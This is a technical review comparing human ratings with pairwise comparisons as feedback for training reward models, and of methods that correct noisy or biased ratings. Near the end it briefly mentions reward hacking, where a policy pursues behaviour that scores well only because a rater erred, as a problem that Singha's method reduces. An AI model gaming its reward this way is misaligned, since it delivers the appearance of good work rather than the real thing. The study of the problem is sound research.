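Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, studied both ratings and comparisons, from the human judgements to the systems trained on them. They used 400 pairs of German-to-English translations of TED talks. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared the pairs, with the option of no preference. Both groups judged some items twice.

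The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha. The researchers standardised each rater's scores by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the spread. The last row gives the improvement in BLEU over a starting score of 27.0.

| Measure | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after standardising each rater's scores | 0.28 | not applicable |
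| Agreement among the most consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
| Raters' agreement with their own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Ease of the task, from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy) | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Gain in translation quality after training | 1.1 | 0.8 |

People who compared pairs were somewhat more consistent with themselves than people who gave ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). Kreutzer and colleagues had picked pairs that differed widely in quality, which should have made the comparisons easier. Standardising the ratings removed much of the harshness and generosity that comparisons are supposed to avoid.

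*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites agreement of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons as evidence that ratings are more reliable. Those figures come from raters the researchers selected for consistency, using a different cutoff for each format. Without the selection, agreement was practically the same for both formats.

The reward models differed more. Kreutzer and colleagues checked them against the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a human reference. The correlation with this number was −0.22 for the predictions of the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for those of the model trained on comparisons. A stronger negative correlation is better because good translations need fewer edits. The difference was similar, −0.26 against −0.13, when they replaced the human raters with an automatic quality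 score. The advantage of ratings therefore came at least partly from the extra information in a number, or from the way the models learned from it, and not from more reliable raters.

Ratings don't always work, even in large numbers. In an earlier project, members of the same group failed to improve a translation system using about 148,000 star ratings from users for some 70,000 translated product titles. They blamed unreliable ratings. Each title had only about two ratings on average, so errors had little chance to cancel. In a 2019 Heidelberg University blog post, *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Riezler complains that researchers often assert the advantages of comparisons without any empirical evidence.

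### Why translation contests switched to scores

The Conference on Machine Translation, which runs the field's best-known annual competition, moved from comparisons to scores. For years, its judges ranked five translations of the same sentence at a time, and the organisers split each ranking into ten comparisons. In 2016 the organisers tried direct assessment, a scoring method that Yvette Graham and colleagues had developed a few years earlier, alongside the rankings. They made it the main method in 2017.

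In direct assessment, a judge sees one translation and moves a slider from 0 to 100 to show how well it expresses the meaning of a reference text. The organisers standardise each judge's scores. They mix in deliberately damaged translations and exclude judges who don't score them clearly lower. In 2016, direct assessment and comparisons ranked the competing systems in much the same order, and the direct assessment scores also showed how far apart the systems were in quality.

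This worked because the competition only needs an average for each system. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 1,000 scores is typically off by about 0.8 points. A reward model has to learn from individual answers, and often gets only one score for each, so the competition's success doesn't directly apply to reward models.

Averaging didn't remove every problem in the competition either. In 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in translations from the 2020 contest. The resulting ranking of the systems was quite different from the one based on crowdworkers' direct scores.

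### Saying how much better

A rater can also compare two options and say how strongly they prefer one. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, people watched two videos of a robot and moved a slider towards the one they preferred. The middle position meant no preference, and either end a strong one. If people made no errors, the slider position would be

$$\psi=\frac{r(P)-r(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

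Here *r(P)* and *r(Q)* are the rewards of the two movements, *δ* is the largest difference between any two movements, and *α* is the fraction of that difference at which the person pushes the slider all the way. Beyond that point, the slider stays at 1 or −1. A rater's general harshness cancels out, as in an ordinary comparison, but people can still differ in how readily they use the ends of the slider, so the learning algorithm estimates *α* along with the reward.

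In simulated driving, an algorithm that chose informative questions learned more from 20 slider answers than from 20 choices between "A", "B" and "about equal". The similarity between the learned and true reward weights (maximum 1) was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the choices. The simulated slider errors had a spread of 0.1. After pilot trials, the researchers used 0.35 for the studies with real people, so people are much noisier than the simulation assumed.

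Two groups, of 18 and 14 people, then taught a robot arm how to serve a drink, answering ten questions per method. Reward models trained on slider answers predicted further slider answers significantly better than those trained on ordinary choices. But people didn't like the resulting movements significantly more. They found ordinary choices slightly easier and didn't consider the slider more expressive.

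Whitfill and Slocum measured strength of preference in money. For each of more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers, five people said how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. One answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and replacing it with a proper answer was worth 6.34 on their scale. Replacing an answer about the nuclear family with a slightly more formal and informative one was worth 0.13. The labellers reported that stating an amount took only 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison.

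A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with a squared error 56% lower than a model trained on wins and losses. The test favoured the first model, because the second wasn't trained on the scale used to grade it. Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model judges chatbots' answers, which is stronger evidence that the amounts help. However, their labellers didn't spend real money. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each person's amounts by that person's spread, which makes the scales comparable only if everyone cares about the improvements to a similar degree.

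### Two reward models from the same answers

The HelpSteer2 data allow a more direct test on language models, because annotators both rated and compared the same answers. They rated two answers to a prompt on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The two kinds of judgement agreed closely: strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. When two answers had the same score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons picked up differences that the five-point scale missed.

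Before filtering, annotators' agreement on the comparisons was 0.489 (weighted kappa). It rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. Agreement on helpfulness scores was 0.791. Removing pairs without a clear winner raises agreement almost automatically, so the higher figure for comparisons is weak evidence that they are more reliable than ratings.

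Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Ratings of five qualities | 92.4% |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, with more weight on strong preferences | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7% |

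Models trained on ratings did better than models trained on plain comparisons, even though the test consists of comparisons. The difference nearly disappeared when the comparisons included the strength of preference. The best of these models was trained on both ratings and comparisons. With about 3,000 test questions, sampling error alone is around half a point, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

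The annotators saw both answers while rating them, so they could compare before choosing a number. People who see one answer at a time may give less consistent ratings. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that turning differences between ratings into comparisons produced poorer reward models than collecting comparisons directly. But Liu and colleagues' robot experiments worked well with scores converted into comparisons, so the drop in quality may depend on how many close pairs there are.

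A program can also judge in either format. The reward models in the table score one answer at a time. Wang and colleagues trained another version of the model to read both answers and name the better one, and it reached 90.0%. The best version that also wrote a justification reached 88.1%. The versions also differed in how they produced their verdicts, so these results don't show that judging pairs is worse in general. Skywork-Critic, a pairwise judge of the same size trained on other data, scored 93.3%.

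### Which format suits which project

Comparisons are safer when many people each give only a few judgements, as with the star ratings of product titles, because a rater's harshness is hard to estimate from two or three scores. But if each person rates 50 clips and their scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, their average is accurate to about 0.35 points, and subtracting it from their scores removes most of the harshness.

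Subtracting each rater's average works only if everyone rates a similar mix of clips. In the example with four segments, it would also remove the real difference between the poor segments and the good ones. The linear model would still rank the segments correctly, but its slope would be 0.1 instead of 1. Giving each rater a random selection of clips avoids this problem.

Close options tend to favour comparisons if people can see small differences that a coarse scale hides. How much less noisy the comparisons have to be can be worked out for bell-curve errors and many clips of similar quality. Suppose a rating has an error with spread *σ_c*, and the difference a person perceives in a comparison has an error with spread *σ_o*. If people compare all pairs equally often, the number of comparisons needed to match the accuracy of a set of ratings is

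$$\frac{n_{\text{compare}}}{n_{\text{rate}}}\approx\frac{\pi}{4}\left(\frac{\sigma_o}{\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

If people's errors in perceiving each clip are independent and equally large in both formats, *σ_o* is √2 times *σ_c*, and the project needs 57% more comparisons than ratings. It needs fewer comparisons than ratings only if *σ_o* is below about 1.13 times *σ_c*. Errors that affect both clips alike can bring the ratio of *σ_o* to *σ_c* that low, and so can an unstable rating scale, which raises *σ_c*.

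This threshold depends on how long each judgement takes. In White and colleagues' study, a comparison took about 60% longer than a rating, and at those speeds *σ_o* would have to be below 0.89 times *σ_c*. The time difference would probably be larger for long videos, but judging two short answers side by side takes little longer than judging one.

Ratings or statements of how strongly someone prefers an option are better than simple comparisons when the options are far apart and the size of the difference matters. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people pick the worse option about once in 150 comparisons when the rewards differ by 5 points, and about once in 22,000 when they differ by 10. A project would need thousands of comparisons of the same pair to tell a 5-point difference from a 10-point one. The size matters when a policy has to trade an improvement in one situation against a loss in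 another, but not when a program only picks the best of several answers to the same prompt.

Shah and colleagues recommend trying both ratings and comparisons on a few items with known answers before choosing one. For robot behaviour or chatbot answers, where nobody knows the correct score, a project could at least check how consistently and quickly people judge in each format.

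## How training methods correct for noisy ratings

A project that uses ratings can correct errors while collecting the ratings, before fitting a reward model, in the loss function, or by modeling how raters err. Each correction removes only some errors, and several also remove rating differences that reflect real differences in quality.

### Clearer scales and repeated ratings

The easiest correction is to tell raters what the numbers mean. In the user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, people who rated a simulated hopping robot first learned the order of outcomes from worst to best: an immediate fall, standing briefly, a single hop, and several hops in a row. They could skip a clip if they were unsure, or extend the scale downwards, for example by giving a fall −1 if it was worse than one they had already rated 0.

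As with other anchored scales, these descriptions should reduce drift and contrast effects, but they don't help a rater who misjudges what happened in the clip. The study had no group that rated without the descriptions, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

A scale with fewer levels hides small errors but doesn't remove them. Suppose a person's impressions of a clip have a random error of 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Rounding to even numbers, which leaves six levels, raises the total error to about 1.5 points, and allowing only "good" or "bad" raises it to about 2. Using six levels reduces accuracy only slightly, but it improves accuracy only if people place the boundaries between levels more consistently than they would on a finer scale. Participants in the hopping-robot study could choose their own number of levels. They used between 4 and 12, averaging 6.6 for the hopping robot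 and 6.2 for a robot arm.

Random error falls with the square root of the number of ratings, but differences in harshness cancel only if the ratings come from different people. When *m* people each rate a clip *k* times, the error of the average has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2}{mk}}$$

*τ* is the spread of harshness between people, and *σ* is the random error of one rating. If *τ* is 1 and *σ* is 1.4, averaging four ratings from one person leaves an error of 1.2 points, while averaging one rating from each of four people leaves 0.9. More ratings from that one person would never bring the error below 1 point.

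Rating new clips is usually a better use of the budget than rating the same clips again. In a linear model, one rating each for 100 clips gives as precise an estimate of the slope as four ratings each for 25 equally varied clips, and the 100 clips cover more kinds of behaviour. Repeat ratings are useful mainly for measuring how noisy the ratings are.

### Standardising each rater's scores

As Kreutzer and colleagues did with translation ratings, a project can subtract each rater's average and divide by the spread of their scores:

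$$z=\frac{v-\bar v_i}{s_i}$$

In the table, a generous rater uses a narrower part of the scale than a harsh rater, but standardising their scores makes them identical.

| Clip | True reward | Generous rater | Harsh rater | Standardised score, either rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 1 | −1.34 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 3 | −0.45 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 5 | 0.45 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 7 | 1.34 |

Now suppose the generous rater sees only A and B, and the harsh rater sees only C and D. Each rater's two scores become −1 and 1, so the real difference between the pairs disappears and clip B scores higher than clip C. A line fitted to these scores rises by 0.2 per point of true reward, compared with 0.45 if both raters had seen all four clips. The raw scores are even worse, with a slope of −0.15, which reverses the order.

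A project can instead fit a harshness value for each rater along with the reward. In the split example, this gives a slope of 0.75, between the generous rater's own slope of 0.5 and the harsh rater's slope of 1. This works because in a linear model, reward has to rise at the same rate in both pairs of clips. A neural network doesn't have this constraint, so both people must rate some of the same clips. With ten shared clips and random errors of 1.4 points, the estimated difference in harshness is typically off by about 0.6 points.

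Training a separate model for each rater avoids the problem but leaves each model with far fewer ratings. None of these methods corrects drift, contrast effects or random error. Subtracting a moving average of a rater's scores would adjust for drifting standards, but it would also hide real improvement in the agent.

### Sorting ratings into good and bad

Yu and colleagues designed a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) for learning algorithms that take praise or criticism as input. It turns each rating into a good or bad label with a weight, and updates its standard for a good rating as more ratings arrive.

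The filter starts by splitting the first 20 ratings at their average. It then puts each new rating in whichever group leaves the two groups further apart, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance the values in one group would have to move to match the other. When every rating in the good group is higher than every rating in the bad group, it equals the difference between the groups' averages.

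Suppose the good group contains 7, 8 and 9 and the bad group contains 2, 3 and 4, so the distance between their averages is 5. Adding a 6 to the good group would reduce the distance to 4.5, and adding the 6 to the bad group would reduce the distance to 4.25, so the 6 counts as good. A 5 would count as bad. But if the good group had nine ratings that averaged 8, the same 5 would count as good, because a single rating changes a large group's average less.

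STEADY then calculates a weight. For a rating on the far side of its group's average from the other group, the weight is

$$c=1+\left|\int_{\mu'}^{\mu}\phi(x)\,dx\right|+\left|\int_{\mu}^{f}\phi(x)\,dx\right|$$

Here *f* is the new rating, *φ* is the distribution of ratings in its group, *μ* is that group's average and *μ′* is the other group's average. The first integral is the share of the group's ratings between the two averages, which is about half when the groups are well separated. The second is the share between the group's average and the new rating. An extreme rating therefore gets a weight of nearly 2, so a 10 becomes a reward of about +2 and a 0 becomes about −2.

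Ratings on the side nearer the other group should get less weight, so the published formula subtracts the first integral for them. But it still adds the second integral, which gives a borderline rating more weight than one near its group's average. This may be a misprint.

Finally, if the new rating is within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, STEADY swaps the lowest good rating with the highest bad one, unless the new rating is one of those two. The swap is meant to correct early sorting mistakes.

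Yu and colleagues tested the filter by training controllers with TAMER on the ratings from their button-pressing study. Each method had 45 controllers, one for each participant, and each controller ran ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14.

| Feedback used for training | Average return below STEADY |
|---|---|
| Good-or-bad answers from a separate group | 4.22 |
| Ratings above 5 count as good, the rest as bad | 4.99 |
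| Raw ratings minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Ratings above the average of the last 20 count as good | 6.07 |

The fixed cutoff of 5 probably did badly because people use the scale differently. Someone who rates every clip between 6 and 10 would count as praising everything the robot does. A moving average adapts to each person, but it did worst, perhaps because it hid the difference between a run of good movements and a run of bad ones.

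The comparison leaves out ordinary standardising, so it doesn't show whether STEADY needs its more complicated rules. It also covers only one task, with five possible actions. STEADY adapts to a rater's harshness and range, but it doesn't remove contrast effects or random errors that put a rating in the wrong group. If the agent does nothing right in its first 20 clips, the least bad ones still count as good.

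### Class boundaries in the loss

A loss function can also allow for differences in how people use a scale. In White and colleagues' rating-based reinforcement learning, the reward model predicts a return for each segment, and the program rescales these predictions to run from 0 to 1. Boundaries divide this range into one interval per rating level. If the predicted return is *R*, the probability that the person gives rating *i* is

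$$Q(i)=\frac{e^{-k(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R-B_j)(R-B_{j+1})}}$$

Here *Bᵢ* and *Bᵢ₊₁* are the ends of the interval for rating *i*, and a larger *k* means less noise. Training minimises the negative log probability of the rating the person gave.

With five equal intervals and *k* = 30, a segment with a predicted return of 0.5 has a 62% probability of getting the middle rating, 19% for each neighbouring rating and 0.5% for each end of the scale. The penalty is 0.5 for the middle rating, 1.7 for a neighbour and 5.3 for an end. Under this model, small errors are common and large ones are very rare, so occasional random ratings can still do a lot of damage.

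The program sets the boundaries from the share of segments given each rating. If a person gives the lowest rating to 20 of 100 segments, the first boundary lies halfway between the 20th and 21st lowest predicted returns. A harsh rater gets higher boundaries, and the ratings don't have to be evenly spaced. This removes the effects of a single rater's harshness and uneven use of the scale, but not the errors that come from pooling raters with different standards.

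The loss also removes some real differences between segments with the same rating. A middle rating is most likely when the predicted return is near the centre of its interval. White and colleagues say this holds for every rating, but the highest and lowest ratings are most likely at the ends of the return range, because the *R*² term is the same for every rating and cancels out. In the example, the top rating has a probability of 76% at the centre of its interval and 92% at a return of 1. Training therefore moves the predicted returns of segments with a middle rating towards the centre of their interval, and those of segments with the highest or lowest rating towards the ends of the range.

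*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of classification with a regression that predicts a number. The weights on the two are learned during training. The paper reports better results than earlier rating-based methods, but its tests used only simulated ratings.

### Using only the order of the ratings

A method called R4, from *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, needs no boundaries. It draws one segment from each rating level, ranks the segments by predicted return and compares the ranks with the ratings:

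$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(q_i-c_i)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of levels, *qᵢ* is a segment's rank and *cᵢ* is its rating, both counted from 0. Suppose a person rates three segments bad (0), neutral (1) and good (2).

| Predicted returns for bad, neutral, good | Ranks | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 1, 0, 2 | 0.67 |
| 2, 3, 6 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 600 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 |

Ordinary ranks jump when two predictions change places and otherwise stay the same, so they provide no useful gradient for training. R4 uses soft ranks, which change gradually as the predictions change. As the first two predictions in the top row get closer, their ranks might become 0.6 and 0.4, which reduces the loss to 0.24.

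As the last row shows, R4 is unaffected by one rater's harshness or uneven steps between scores, but it can't learn from their ratings whether the gap between bad and neutral is larger than the gap between neutral and good.

The paper proves that a reward function minimises the loss if and only if it gives every segment in a higher level more reward than every segment in a lower one. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors. If someone accidentally rates an excellent segment as bad, the true reward no longer minimises the loss, and a flexible model can fit the mistake.

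According to an argument in an appendix, R4 still learns to order segments correctly from noisy ratings if better segments get higher ratings on average. But the argument doesn't account for the effect of drawing segments by their noisy ratings. Most segments also get only one rating, so errors have to cancel out across similar segments. Pooling ratings from generous and harsh raters can put even the averages in the wrong order.

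The main simulations tested R4 against White and colleagues' method and three methods that learn from comparisons. They used six robot tasks and ratings without errors. Every method received the same number of answers, although a comparison covers two segments. The table gives the average final return over five runs.

| Task | R4 | Rating-based reinforcement learning | Best of the three comparison methods |
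|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

These differences are large, but the paper overstates how certain some of them are. It reports that R4 learned significantly faster than all four rivals in three tasks. The learning-curve statistics in its appendix meet the paper's threshold for significance against all four rivals only in the humanoid task.

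R4 also tolerated noise well in a test on a simulated double pendulum, where the experimenters moved some ratings up or down by one level. With 80% of the ratings changed, it did about as well as the older method with 10% changed. This is a favourable test for R4, because equal numbers of upward and downward errors largely preserve the order of the average ratings.

### Eight people and two robots

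The user study had eight participants. Seven rated clips of a robot arm that had to reach a target and stay there, and six rated the hopping robot. For each person and task, the researchers trained five reward models on 100 ratings, then used each model to train an agent.

The hopping robot reached an average return of 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the older method. The arm reached −27.7 with R4 and −44.6 with the older method, where numbers closer to zero are better. Both differences were statistically significant (*p* < 0.006).

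However, the arm clips that people rated had an average return of −13.3, so by this measure the trained arms did worse than the average clip. The environment's reward may not match what people wanted, since raters were told to prefer slow, controlled movements. Still, the available numbers for the arm show that R4 beat another method but don't establish that 100 ratings were enough to teach the task well.

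Some participants put only one clip in a rating level. R4 builds each ranking by drawing one clip from every level, so a clip alone in its level appears in every ranking, while a clip that shares its level with 30 others appears in about one in 31. This keeps common ratings from outweighing rare ones, but it also means a mistake in a rare rating does much more harm.

### Estimating how reliable the feedback is

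A reward model has to decide how seriously to take a surprising answer. For comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model can include a reliability coefficient *β*:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(R_A-R_B)}}$$

At *β* = 0 the person chooses at random, and when *β* is large they almost always pick the better option. Many researchers set *β* to 1 for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues instead estimate it separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They tell a person what reward to pursue, collect some feedback, and choose the *β* that makes this feedback most probable.

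Overestimating a person's reliability, by setting *β* too high, is worse than underestimating it. Suppose a person slips and picks an option that is two points worse. Under the true reward, this choice has a probability of 12% with *β* = 1 but only 0.25% with *β* = 3, so at the higher value a single slip is strong evidence against the true reward. With a low *β*, the model learns more cautiously and can still recover.

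In simulated grid worlds, estimating *β* led to better policies when feedback was very noisy. It also helped with some systematic errors, such as when simulated people cared too much about immediate rewards. It didn't help when they were too optimistic about what would happen, because no value of *β* described their choices well. In a study with seven people, estimating *β* improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult to give by using slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

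Ghosal and colleagues didn't test ratings. For ratings, the equivalent of *β* is *σ*, the size of the random error. With one rater and a squared-error loss, knowing *σ* changes nothing, because *σ* only multiplies the whole loss by a constant. Knowing *σ* helps when a project combines several raters, or combines ratings with comparisons. If each rating is weighted by 1/*σ*², a person with a *σ* of 2.8 points counts a quarter as much as one with a *σ* of 1.4. But if the project estimates *σ* from repeated ratings alone, a person who is consistently wrong gets a high weight.

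### Filtering suspect labels

A filter can also detect individual ratings that are probably wrong. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) does this for good-or-bad feedback. The method first trains a classifier on a few dozen correct labels to predict whether the teacher would call an action good. In each batch of new feedback, it keeps the labels that best fit the classifier's predictions and flips some of those that fit worst. It then trains both the policy and the classifier on the resulting labels.

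The method learned to balance a pole on a cart with up to 40% of labels wrong, though its performance was unstable at that level. In a harder moon-landing task, it succeeded with 30% of labels wrong but not with 40%. In the pole task with 30% wrong, a version that did not flip labels was tested, and about 95% of the labels it kept were eventually correct.

Without the filter, the agent could learn to balance the pole even when 40% of the labels were wrong, provided it had unlimited feedback, because random errors average out. With a limited number of labels, its performance fell and it lost skills it had already learned. Filtering is therefore most useful when feedback is scarce, but some of that feedback must be reliable for the method to work. It still worked when 10% or 20% of the classifier's first labels were wrong, but did worse at 30%.

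All the feedback came from a program whose labels flipped at random, at a rate given to the filter in advance. Real raters can misjudge consistently, and the classifier would learn those errors too. The filter may also reject a correct label for a rare action because it looks unusual.

Flipping doesn't carry over directly to a 0 to 10 scale. If a 2 looks wrong, the correct rating could be almost anything, so a program would have to drop the 2 or give it less weight. This could remove occasional random ratings, but it would miss a 7 that should have been an 8.

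### Discounting rewards that raters dispute

Another option, used in Singha's method, is to keep all the ratings of each action, average them, and reduce the reward's influence on training when they vary widely. The method also reduces the reward's influence when several copies of the agent's value estimate disagree, which often means that the agent has little experience with the action.

This can stop a policy from pursuing behaviour that scores well only because one rater made a mistake. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, but the three human annotators were simulated. Three ratings are also too few to estimate disagreement well. If their errors follow a bell curve, the measured spread will be less than a third of the true spread for about one action in ten, and the agent will rely too heavily on those rewards.

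The method relies on ratings varying more where they are wrong. If every rater overvalues smooth movement, their ratings agree and the mistaken reward keeps its full weight. But a harsh rater and a generous one can seem to disagree about everything even if they rank every action the same way. Standardising each rater's scores first would prevent this apparent disagreement.
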